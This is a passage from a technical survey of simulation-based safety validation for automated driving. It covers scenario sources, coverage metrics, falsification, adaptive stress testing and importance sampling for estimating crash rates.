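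The recordings also lack some of the events testers need most. The hardest braking in the filtered set was 3.3 m/s², while the regulation specifies 6 m/s². Harder braking occurs in highD, but mostly at speeds the filter excludes. The data contain no crashes or crossing pedestrians, and hardly any stationary vehicles. Engineers who took the parameter ranges straight from the data would leave out the emergency stop.

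### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can turn crash reports into runnable scenarios much faster than experts can. Safa and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the summary and sketch of a crash along with the relevant traffic rules. The model filled in a form with fixed fields for the weather, the road, each vehicle's behaviour and the rules broken, then checked its entries against the report. A template converted the form into a Scenic program.

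The team sampled 100 CIREN cases and compared the model's forms with hand-written ones for 50 of them. The weather and road fields were all correct. So were 98% of the entries for broken rules and 97% of those for the vehicles. Some of the errors came from ambiguous arrows in police sketches. The team then generated 2,000 random variations of each scenario, and two people rated how well 20 representative samples matched the original crash. For the best two scenarios, more than 80% of the ratings were a full match.

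These checks measure agreement with the report, which is only part of realism. If the report gives no speed, the template defaults to 10 m/s and can vary it between 8 and 12 m/s. If the report gives no direction for the other vehicle, the template has it approach head-on, because that is the most dangerous case. The 2,000 variations therefore cover ranges that the engineers chose, which may differ from the speeds at which such crashes happen. The form also lists only cars and trucks as road users.

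When Safa and colleagues ran the scenarios with Autoware, an open-source driving system, the expected traffic violations occurred consistently. This confirms that the scenarios recreate the crashes, but it is weaker evidence about Autoware. The T-junction scenario, for instance, includes the original brake failure, which forces a vehicle into the junction whatever the software does.

Hodge and colleagues used two smaller language models that run on a laptop, one to write scenarios and the other to criticise them. A program checks the format, a simulator runs the scenario, and the result determines whether the first model should write something similar or new. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles, so the findings may not carry over to traffic.

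The team generated 512 scenarios with the models and 512 with each of two random generators, and ran every scenario 50 times. The robot failed more often in the models' scenarios, but its typical score was also higher, which suggests that the models produced many easy layouts and a few very hard ones. The first model made formatting errors when asked for more than four scenarios at once, and it exceeded the permitted obstacle size when the team removed the description of the room from its instructions. A program can catch both kinds of error, but it is harder to check automatically whether a traffic scenario could plausibly happen, because that requires some comparison with real traffic.

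### Describing entries in the same terms

The six PEGASUS layers give engineers a common structure for comparing entries from crash reports and drone videos, which contain very different information. For the crash on the two-lane road, the first layer contains a straight two-way road, the second a broken centre line, the fourth two cars with one drifting across, and the fifth cloudy daylight. A ConScenD cut-in has a motorway in the first layer and exact sizes, positions and speeds in the fourth. Its fifth layer, for weather, is empty, so Tenbrock and colleagues had to add a weather description before the files would run in the simulator CARLA.

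The layers also let engineers change one part of an entry and keep the rest, for example by running all 136 cut-ins in rain. But real drivers may leave larger gaps when it rains, so a dry-weather gap on a wet road may rarely or never occur. Schütt and colleagues found that most methods for acquiring scenarios change only the moving objects in the fourth layer.

### Counting attributes and scenario classes

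Coverage is a fraction, so measuring it requires choosing a denominator. The simplest is a list of ODD attributes. Distance driven doesn't work because there is no total distance to divide by.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods of generating scenarios on six attributes, including road types, the presence of pedestrians and cyclists, and regional traffic rules. A method receives between 0.10 and 1.00 for each attribute, and its coverage score is 100 times the average. A method that received 0.10 for pedestrians and cyclists and 1.00 for the other five attributes would score 85.

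Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO combined attributes with scenario classes, such as "cut-in" or "vehicle ahead brakes". In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp attach tags to each scenario, for example "actor at left". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in class C with tag L, their measure is

coverage(n) = [ Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ] ÷ (n × number of tags × number of classes),

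where the sum runs over every pair of tag and class. Each pair needs n examples to count in full, and further examples add nothing.

More than 200,000 scenarios in ten classes were extracted from the highD dataset. With 18 tags, coverage was 100% even when every pair of tags needed ten examples. The tags describe the types, positions and movements of vehicles, but not weather, light or the shape of the road.

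They also measured the share of recorded time that fell within at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, the ego vehicle either had no other vehicles around it or had only vehicles whose behaviour matched none of the ten classes. Adding one class, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100% without adding any data. Time coverage is therefore useful for finding omissions in a list of classes, but adding a broad enough class can always bring it to 100%.

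### Counting relations between road users

The framework that Mühlenstädt and Bause published in February 2026 represents each scene as a graph, which captures relations between road users that a list of tags does not describe. Every road user is a node, and a link between two nodes means that one follows or leads the other, drives in a neighbouring lane or comes from the opposite direction.

The program finds these relations from a map of the lanes. It links vehicles in the same lane up to 100 metres apart and vehicles in neighbouring lanes up to 50 metres apart. For oncoming traffic, the limit is 100 metres ahead but only 10 metres behind, since a car that has already passed matters less. The program leaves out links that others imply, so for three cars in a row, it links the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third.

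Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 small graphs by hand, called archetypes, such as a cut-in or a platoon at an intersection. They searched for these archetypes in 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, recorded by test vehicles in six American cities, and in 2,050 scenes they generated in CARLA. Overall node coverage was 62%, so more than a third of the road users did not fit any archetype.

The comparison also showed gaps in the simulated traffic. A cut-out at an intersection, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in simulation, at 42.3% against 31.8% in the recordings. These differences arose partly because the team's script generated the simulated traffic more or less at random. The paper also reports large differences in how often overtaking and merging occur together with other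 patterns, but those figures are hard to interpret because neither is among the 18 archetypes.

To avoid defining archetypes by hand, the team trained a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. An engineer could then look for recorded scenes with no simulated scene nearby. The paper proposes this as a coverage measure but gives no coverage figure. The measure's reliability depends on what the network learned to treat as similar. The team trained it to match scenes with copies missing about a tenth of their links, chosen at random, and a missing link could be the one to a car about to cut in.

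### Counting states of a behaviour model

Scene graphs mostly describe single moments, while a behaviour model describes how one arrangement of vehicles leads to another. VIVAS, a testing framework developed with funding from the European Space Agency, uses such a model to generate scenarios and to count them. *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) applies it to a three-lane motorway.

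The ego vehicle sits in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and two other cars can each occupy any of the eight cells around it. A scenario specifies the cells of both cars at one moment and at a later one, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. The researchers chose 144 of these as interesting. For each, they used a model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model, to try to prove that the scenario could never happen. Any counterexample it found was a course of events in which the scenario did happen, so it could serve as a test.

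The model checker found one for each of the 144, in less than ten seconds on average. The researchers then ran each in CARLA from three starting positions, with a learned driving system called InterFuser controlling the ego vehicle. A monitor checked whether the cars passed through the intended cells. Only 81 of the 144 scenarios took place as intended in at least one run. In the others, the ego vehicle drove slightly too fast or too slowly, or the simulated cars accelerated and braked differently from those in the model.

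Coverage was therefore 100% in the model and 56% in simulation, or 2% when measured against all 4,096 combinations. InterFuser hit a car in front in 25 of the scenarios that took place as intended. In another 36 scenarios, it crashed only in runs that did not go as intended. VIVAS reports those crashes but does not count the runs towards coverage.

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, March 2026) derives the denominator for coverage from traffic law. Each rule has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and a postcondition, which states what the car must do. A test in which the precondition never holds provides no evidence about the rule, so STADA works out the ways each precondition can become true. For example, one rule applies once the ego vehicle is behind another vehicle, in the same lane and too close to it. Beforehand, at least one of these three conditions must be false,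 which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 possibilities, of which four are physically feasible. STADA builds a starting scene for each, chooses paths that should make the precondition true, and adjusts the other vehicles' speeds to keep them near the ego vehicle.

Saha and colleagues tested rules based on Virginia's driving laws with two learned driving systems. In 80 simulations, STADA covered 12 of 15 feasible configurations (80%). Random traffic with ten times as many vehicles as their basic random method covered 5 (33%). One of the 12 belongs to a rule they relaxed after no method had satisfied the original, which required two vehicles to reach an intersection within the same twentieth of a second. A third method, which used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write Scenic programs, produced working code for only three of the eight rules, so its low score is weak evidence about current language models.

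No method covered the rule about overtaking in the opposing lane, because neither driving system would overtake that way. Coverage measured on completed runs therefore depends partly on the system under test.

### When equal coverage gives unequal results

All of STADA's simulations used one map and clear noon weather, so a test set that covered 80% of the rule configurations covered hardly any of the ODD. Two coverage measures can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that the ODD has four attributes with two values each: a straight or curved road, dry or wet, day or night, and a car or a truck as the other vehicle. With only one other vehicle, the VIVAS grid has 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of starting and finishing cells.

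Test set A contains two cut-ins, both from the front-left cell to the cell ahead. One has a car on a straight, dry road by day, and the other has a truck on a curved, wet road at night. Test set B contains all 64 pairs of cells, always with a car on a straight, dry road by day.

| Measure | Test set A | Test set B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute values | 8 of 8 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Combinations of attribute values | 2 of 16 (13%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
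| Pairs of starting and finishing cells | 1 of 64 (2%) | 64 of 64 (100%) |

Neither set is adequate, but a developer who reported only the most flattering figure could claim 100% for either. (The next section covers test sets designed to include combinations of values.)

Measures with different denominators can be expected to disagree. It is more worrying if two test sets have the same score on one measure and still lead to different conclusions about the system. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, make this a requirement for any test method. If X₁ and X₂ are two sets of test cases and Y₁ and Y₂ are the system's responses, then

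coverage(X₁) = coverage(X₂) implies score(X₁, Y₁) ≈ score(X₂, Y₂),

where the score expresses how likely the system is to meet the requirement. It can be as simple as the share of tests passed. The theory behind the method should also estimate how far apart the two scores can be.

Test set A fails this requirement, as two choices of concrete values show. In both, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s, the other vehicle drives at 22 m/s, and the system takes one second to react. With a gap of 60 metres, the ego vehicle needs to brake at only about 0.6 m/s² and passes both tests. With a gap of 10 metres and a two-second lane change, it has 2 metres left when it begins to brake. It would need to brake at 16 m/s², which is more than a car's tyres can deliver, so it crashes in both tests. Coverage is identical on all three measures in the table, but the pass rate falls from 100% to zero.

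The VIVAS experiment shows the same problem with a real driving system, InterFuser. The researchers ran the same 144 scenarios with the other cars in three different starting positions, so the three test sets had equal coverage in the model. InterFuser crashed in 3 scenarios (2%) when the other cars started 3.5 metres ahead of it, in 17 (12%) when they started level with it, and in 54 (38%) when they started 3.5 metres behind.

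Counting only the runs that went as intended brings the results from the forward and level starts closer together. Coverage was 68 scenarios from the forward start, with InterFuser crashing in 2, and 73 from the level start, with crashes in 4. From the rear start, coverage fell to 45 scenarios, with 19 crashes. A stricter measure may therefore come closer to meeting the requirement, but comparing two test sets with so few crashes gives only weak evidence that it does.

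A measure satisfies the requirement only if the system behaves similarly in all the cases that the measure counts as one. This is the smoothness assumption again, which learned perception can violate. Developers could check it by running one system on many test sets with equal coverage and reporting how much the results vary. De Gelder and colleagues, Mühlenstädt and Bause, and Saha and colleagues do not report such a check. Until someone does, these measures are better suited to finding gaps in a test set than to deciding when testing is complete. Li and colleagues themselves test the most critical configurations, an approach that a later section covers.

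### Estimating what the library lacks

All these measures compare a test set with a list someone drew up. Engineers can judge whether that list is complete by plotting the number of scenario classes found against the number of scenarios collected. This discovery curve rises steeply at first and flattens as new classes become rare.

Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces it to work by Ronald Fisher and colleagues on animal populations and to I. J. Good's later insight that the number of things seen exactly once helps estimate the chance of seeing something new. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next scenario belongs to an unseen class as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once in n scenarios.

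The discovery curve can also be extended beyond the data. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) treats the number of new species as a function of the number of further samples. In the classical Good–Toulmin estimate, if t is the number of further scenarios divided by n, the expected number of new classes is

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …,

where f₂ is the number of classes seen twice, and so on. Suppose a library of 1,000 scenarios has 12 classes seen once, 5 seen twice, 2 seen three times and the rest seen at least ten times. The chance that the next scenario is of a new kind is about 1.2%. Another 500 scenarios should reveal about 6 − 1.25 + 0.25 = 5 new classes. The estimate becomes unstable when t is greater than 1, so it cannot predict what ten times as much data would reveal.

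*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) assumes that one category is missing, chooses a probability for it, and calculates how many scenarios would be needed to be confident of having seen every category, including the missing one. This is known as the coupon collector's problem. A category that makes up 0.1% of scenarios has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000. The result shows only that the data would probably contain a missing category if that category were at least as common as assumed.

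Roßberg and colleagues used a neural network to sort highD scenarios into a chosen number of categories. More categories describe the traffic more accurately but require more data. If all categories are equally common, it takes about 50 scenarios to be 95% confident of seeing all of them when there are ten, and about 760 when there are a hundred.

The choice of categories affects the Good–Turing estimate even more. The estimate is 100% if engineers treat every combination of exact speeds and gaps as its own category, because each category then occurs once, and zero if they put everything into a single category such as "motorway driving". A program that always assigns a scenario to the nearest existing category, as Roßberg and colleagues' network does, will never detect a new category.

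All these estimates also assume that each scenario is drawn independently from the same population. Twenty cut-ins in one traffic jam are not independent, and six sites around Cologne don't represent all motorways. A discovery curve can flatten because engineers have already recorded every kind of scenario those sites produce, then rise again at the first site with snow or a different road layout.

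Seeing a class once is also a low standard for testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. For a driving library, engineers could set that minimum at the number they need to estimate realistic parameter ranges.

Finally, the risk from unseen classes can be large even when the probability of meeting one is small, because rare situations may cause a large share of the worst crashes. The 3/n bound for a clean driving record also applies here. Even if the 200,000 scenarios from highD were independent, a class's absence from them would show with 95% confidence only that it occurs less than about once in every 67,000 scenarios.

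## Choosing which concrete scenarios to run

A logical scenario contains far more concrete scenarios than anyone can simulate. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10¹⁰ combinations. At ten seconds a run, 1,000 simulators working in parallel would need about three years, and an eleventh parameter would raise that to 32 years. The motorway cut-in described earlier has only four parameters, so with ten values for each, the same simulators would need less than two minutes. But its parameters fix the other car's behaviour in advance. If that car's acceleration can instead take any of 31 values every tenth of a second, there are about 10¹⁴⁹ possible sequences over ten seconds.

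Engineers can shrink the space by dropping parameters if they know which ones matter. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, simulated a right turn across a pedestrian's path and found that one of their three parameters, the speed of another car, had almost no effect. But dropping the wrong parameter makes scenarios less accurate. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) removed the parameter for sideways speed by treating a cut-in as an instant lane change, and on most measures the simplified scenarios reproduced the original failures much less accurately.

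Which of the remaining scenarios to run depends on what the engineers want to learn. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish finding a failure from estimating how probable failure is. A found failure is a single scenario x in which the system breaks a requirement. Engineers can replay it, look for the cause and check the repair. A failure probability takes in every scenario, weighted by p(x), its probability in real traffic:

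P(fail) = Σ p(x) · F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it does not. (With continuous parameters, the sum becomes an integral.) A list of 500 failures does not reveal how often any of them would happen, and a probability of one in a million does not tell a programmer what to fix.

### Grids and random draws

The simplest way to choose runs is to lay a grid over the parameter ranges. With the step widths used earlier, the cut-in grid has 13,860 points, including gaps of 20 and 25 metres but nothing between them. Suppose the system switches from one radar to another when tracking a vehicle 21 to 24 metres away, and misjudges the vehicle's speed if the lane change begins during the switch. All 13,860 runs could pass. Halving every step would add a gap of 22.5 metres and expose the fault, but it would raise the total to 178,227 runs.

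Neurohr and colleagues warn that any such discretisation leaves gaps where safety violations can go undetected, while a very fine one produces many redundant tests. Engineers can place more points around the values most common in real traffic, but they may then miss the unlikely combinations that lead to a crash.

Random draws avoid the regular gaps of a grid. If engineers draw scenarios from p(x), the fraction of runs that fail also estimates the failure probability, unlike the fraction on a grid. After n runs without a failure, the 3/n bound applies to encounters as it does to miles, and finding rare failures again takes an enormous number of runs.

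### Covering every pair of values

A combinatorial test set relies on the idea that a fault usually needs only a few particular values to coincide. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, explain why two conditions often matter together. If glare hides the vehicle ahead in one camera frame, the tracking software will very likely fill the gap. For the glare to cause harm, the situation must also be dangerous, such as when the car is following that vehicle too closely.

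Suppose a road can be straight or curved, dry or wet, and lit by day or dark at night. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Road | Surface | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Straight | Dry | Day |
| 2 | Straight | Wet | Night |
| 3 | Curved | Dry | Night |
| 4 | Curved | Wet | Day |

With ten parameters of ten values each, any two parameters have 100 pairs of values. One test can cover only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. The number of tests needed stays far below the 10¹⁰ possible combinations because each test covers a pair of values for all 45 pairings of parameters at once. Covering every triple takes at least 1,000 tests, and covering every group of four takes at least 10,000.

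The four tests in the table would miss a failure that occurs only on a curved, wet road at night. In the larger example, 100 tests can include at most 100 of the 1,000 triples for any three parameters. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of software failures. Those studies concerned software in general, and the pattern may not hold for a neural network that responds to thousands of pixels together.

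Combinatorial sets also require discrete values, so, like grids, they miss the values in between. The 2018 paper therefore uses them for discrete choices and searches the continuous parameters separately. *ComOpT* (2021) similarly repeatedly picks the mix of weather, manoeuvre and road type that covers the most new combinations, then varies the starting positions and speeds within it. Both methods list the failures they find but do not estimate the probability of failure.

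### Measuring how close a run came to a crash

Criticality measures show which runs nearly failed, so that a search program can try similar ones. A pass or fail verdict alone gives the program little guidance, for example when the first hundred runs all pass.

The most common measure is time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed. In the concrete cut-in, the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed 8 m/s, which gives a TTC of 2.5 seconds. Suppose the ego vehicle takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². When it starts to brake, the gap is 12 metres and the TTC is 1.5 seconds. The TTC keeps falling for another 0.6 seconds, then rises as the closing speed drops. The gap stops shrinking at 4 metres.

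| Measure | How it works | Worst value in this run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Gap between the two vehicles | 4 m |
| Time to collision | Gap ÷ closing speed | 1.4 s |
| Required deceleration | Closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) | 2.7 m/s² |

These measures can give conflicting results. Some researchers class a TTC below 1.5 seconds as a near miss, yet braking at 2.7 m/s² is moderate. TTC also fails to reflect some dangers. If a car moves in three metres ahead at the ego vehicle's speed, the TTC is infinite, although even slight braking by that car could cause a crash. For crossing paths, engineers can use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

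A requirement written in temporal logic has its own measure, called robustness, of how far a run is from violating it. For the requirement "the gap always stays above 2 metres", a run whose smallest gap is 4 metres has a robustness of 4 − 2 = 2 metres. A negative value means the run violated the requirement. Falsification then becomes a search for the scenario with the lowest robustness.

### Searching for a failure

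Schütt, Otten and Sax describe the search as a loop:

1. Choose starting values for the parameters.
2. Run the simulation.
3. Calculate the criticality of the run.
4. Let an optimiser choose the next values from all the results so far.
5. Repeat until the search reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of runs.

The fourth step used Bayesian optimisation. The program fits a statistical model that predicts the criticality of every untried scenario and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks a scenario that is either predicted to be dangerous or has a very uncertain prediction. In the right-turn example, a truck and a car hid the pedestrian from the ego vehicle. After about 400 runs, the program had mapped a diagonal band of dangerous scenarios, in which the ego vehicle and the pedestrian reached the same place at about the same time. A grid of 20 values for each of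 the three parameters would have taken 8,000 runs.

The result of such a search depends partly on chance. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) notes that a random start leads each search through a different part of the space, so a second search won't return the same values. Falsification methods also tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most severe one, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe or the search may have missed one.

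A large number of failures can also come from a few faults. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, by repeatedly mutating the behaviour of other vehicles and keeping the most promising mutations. They ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they reduced to 156 distinct cases and then to 15 root causes. Patching four of these causes eliminated the corresponding failures. The root causes are useful to Apollo's developers, but the hazard rate of about 2.5% (520 ÷ 20,635) doesn't measure how often Apollo fails in traffic, because the search was designed to find as many hazards as possible.

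### Adaptive stress testing

The loop above sets all the parameters before a run begins. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses a disturbance at every time step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading, and searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee and Mengshoel, 2018) presents the method using the example of an aircraft collision avoidance system.

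The method trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the adversary picks a disturbance a, the simulator advances, and the adversary receives a reward of log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance. Less probable disturbances therefore earn less. To push the adversary towards a collision, a run that ends without one also incurs a large penalty, which grows with the closest distance to a collision reached during the run. The log p(a) rewards add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so among the sequences that end in a collision, the most probable one earns the highest reward.

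*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2019) applied the method to a simple driver model approaching a pedestrian crossing. In one scenario, it revealed that the model did not react to pedestrians until they stepped onto the road, which left too little time to stop.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics reported the first use of the method on a commercial planner. They simulated a car cutting in ahead of an automated truck and added errors to the position the truck perceived. The planner chooses paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, so it is not a learned system.

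With errors drawn at random from the assumed distribution, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. With the trained adversary, it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs. The two results are consistent. The random runs put the failure probability below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, given that distribution of errors. The adversary's runs show that failures exist, but the 94.6% rate measures how good the adversary is at causing them. The failures it caused were also very similar, a problem known as mode collapse.

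The team compared it with a second method, which trains a generative model on random error sequences, keeps the most dangerous 30%, retrains on those and repeats. This produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved errors that were far more likely to occur. A developer deciding what to repair first may find these nine more useful than 280 similar and improbable collisions.

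### Estimating a failure probability

Importance sampling lets engineers oversample dangerous scenarios and still estimate how often the system fails. They draw n scenarios from a proposal distribution q, which favours danger, instead of from the natural distribution p. Each failure then counts with a weight that corrects for the oversampling:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If a scenario is 500 times as likely under the sampling distribution q as it is in real traffic, a failure in that scenario counts as 1/500 of a failure. With this weighting, the estimated failure probability equals the true probability on average.

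Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 has a gap below 10 metres, and the system fails in a tenth of those and in no others. Its failure probability is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random runs would most likely contain no failure. If q gives half the runs a short gap, each short-gap run has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of 1,000 runs drawn from q would fail, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that value. Ordinary random sampling would need about 526,000 runs to reach the same precision.

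A poor choice of q can produce an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. Suppose the system also fails whenever a particular kind of white trailer cuts in, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 cut-ins, at any gap. The true failure probability is now 2 in 10,000. If q never produces the trailer, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 no matter how many runs the engineers add, and the standard error still looks small.

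Suppose instead that q produces the trailer once in 100,000 runs. The estimate is now correct on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. About 99 in 100 studies of 1,000 runs would not include the trailer and would report half the true value. In the remaining study, a single failure with a weight of 10 would raise the estimate to about 50 times the true value. Engineers can therefore trust a small standard error only if they have reason to believe that q covers every important type of failure, including those they have not discovered.

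In the cross-entropy method, a program learns q in stages by drawing scenarios, shifting q towards those that failed, and repeating. Corso and colleagues point out that if no scenario in the first batch fails, the estimate is zero and the program has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is to start with a looser definition of failure, such as a close approach, that 1% to 20% of runs meet, and tighten it each round. This works if close approaches lead towards the real failures, but they would not lead to the white trailer, which causes crashes at any gap.

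*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples, which is stronger than being correct on average. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the probability of failure even when engineers mainly want to find failures, because a good estimator also finds failures and can identify the most probable one.

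### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to construct q for continuous traffic. Nearly all the time, the simulated cars behave like recorded drivers. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a tight cut-in, with a probability learned by a neural network. The network's reward comes directly from the variance of the weighted estimate, so it learns to make the estimate precise rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

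Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a simpler version of this task because almost nothing in normal traffic is relevant to a crash. The network began to learn after the team deleted the uncritical moments, 99.3% of the time steps, from the training data and joined up the rest.

In the main simulation, each test covered 400 metres of a two-lane motorway. The driving model under test crashed in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, and the weights brought the estimate back to the natural rate. Reaching a 30% margin of error took about 91,000 tests on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. This cut the distance needed from 76 million kilometres to about 36,000, a speed-up of roughly 2,100 times.

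The team then drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reached the same margin after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They estimated that natural driving conditions would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, about 100,000 times as many.

The experiments also include a misleading proposal. When the team let the network under training generate its own training data, crashes became more frequent and training seemed to be going well, but estimates of the crash rate from the resulting traffic were too low. The team solved this by keeping the data-gathering behaviour fixed. All these figures also depend on p, the model of how people normally drive. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of vehicles but not the weather, so the estimate doesn't cover the white trailer in low sun.

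### Recent results on learned driving systems

The most striking recent results on learned systems are failures discovered in testing. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end research networks from 2023. An image generator turned the simulated traffic into realistic camera images, so an adversary could attack the whole system, from camera input to planned trajectory.

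Each of the 500 test segments comes from recorded traffic and runs twice. In the first run, the network drives the ego vehicle while the other vehicles follow the recording. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths for one of the other vehicles. The program scores each path by multiplying three factors: how probable the path is, how soon it would hit the ego vehicle's path from the first run, and how smooth it is. In the second run, that other vehicle follows the path with the highest score.

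UniAD completed 87% of the segments in ordinary traffic and 40% with the adversary. VAD's completion rate fell from 81% to 41%. Poor images cannot explain the whole drop, because both conditions used the same generator. They may still have contributed, since UniAD's object-detection score was 38% on real photographs and 18% on generated ones. A network that detects objects poorly may cope with steady traffic but fail when a car suddenly cuts in.

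*DecoupleGS* (2026), which renders the camera images differently, also found that both networks drove worse as scenarios became harder, and that VAD deteriorated more sharply in dense traffic. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners were interested in generating sensor data this way, including for lidar, but worried about the complexity of combining so many stages.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) used a simple two-dimensional motorway simulator, without perception, to attack two controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It first trained an adversary, then replayed the adversary's successful attacks from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. This method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone with the same number of steps. About 200 failures per controller fell into roughly 12 patterns. None of these experiments estimates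 how often the systems would fail in real traffic.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An unconstrained adversary will eventually drive into the side of the ego vehicle, and the developer learns nothing from the crash. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures, and the same kinds repeatedly. In two of the three scenarios that Koren and colleagues tested, the pedestrian was to blame.

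Realism constraints are one way to remove absurd behaviour from scenarios. Geng and colleagues' score penalises improbable and jerky paths, and adaptive stress testing penalises improbable disturbances. But a realistic crash can still be unavoidable, as when a child runs out from between parked cars, so researchers also check whether the system could have prevented the crash.

Warner and colleagues did this by classing a collision as unavoidable if the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s², the most the truck could manage. By this test, four of the nine collisions from their second method were unavoidable and five were the planner's fault. The result depends on when the check begins. If the ego vehicle in the earlier cut-in did not respond to the other car for two seconds, the required deceleration would reach 8 m/s² and the crash would count as unavoidable, although braking at 1.6 m/s² from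 the start would have prevented it. In the truck experiment, the required deceleration passed the limit an average of only 0.23 seconds before impact, so some of those four collisions may have been avoidable a little earlier.

The result of the check also depends on which manoeuvres it allows. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction, varying speed, time gap and road grip. Evasive steering avoided 81% of the collisions and cut the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. A check limited to braking would therefore classify some crashes as unavoidable even though the system could have steered around them.

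Humeniuk and colleagues instead judge the other car's driving. They discard a crash if that car cut in without leaving a safe distance, calculated by assuming it might then brake to a standstill. For speeds of 30 and 22 m/s, their formula requires about 53 metres, so they would discard any crash in the 20-metre cut-in as the other driver's fault, even though a competent system can handle it with moderate braking. Such a strict rule gives developers a list of crashes that are clearly the system's fault, but it hides failures in the close cut-ins that real drivers make.

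Unavoidable crashes need different treatment when engineers estimate a failure probability, because these crashes happen in real traffic too. To estimate a crash rate, engineers need to keep them in F(x), since removing them limits the estimate to the system's own mistakes.

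## Reducing traffic to a few critical configurations

Search methods turn up crashes that no driver could have avoided, and engineers then have to separate these from the avoidable ones. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues first calculate starting positions from which a safe manoeuvre exists, so that any crash is the driving system's fault. They also argue that a few of the hardest positions could stand in for a very large number of easier ones. That would greatly reduce the testing needed, but their own results include cases where the argument fails.

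### Three simplifications

A road network contains endless routes but only a limited number of patterns, such as a motorway section, a slip road or a junction with traffic lights, each with its own rules. Because only the local pattern matters, engineers can test how a vehicle behaves at each one instead of testing whole routes.

A driver can react only to road users within view, so only those matter. Where the view ends, the model assumes the worst case on each road, which is a stationary obstacle on the road ahead and a vehicle arriving at the speed limit on a side road.

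Each vehicle is responsible only for the space that traffic rules assign to it. It must not hit the vehicle ahead, and it must give way to vehicles with priority. If every vehicle follows these rules, vehicles do not need to negotiate with each other, and engineers can test one vehicle at a time.

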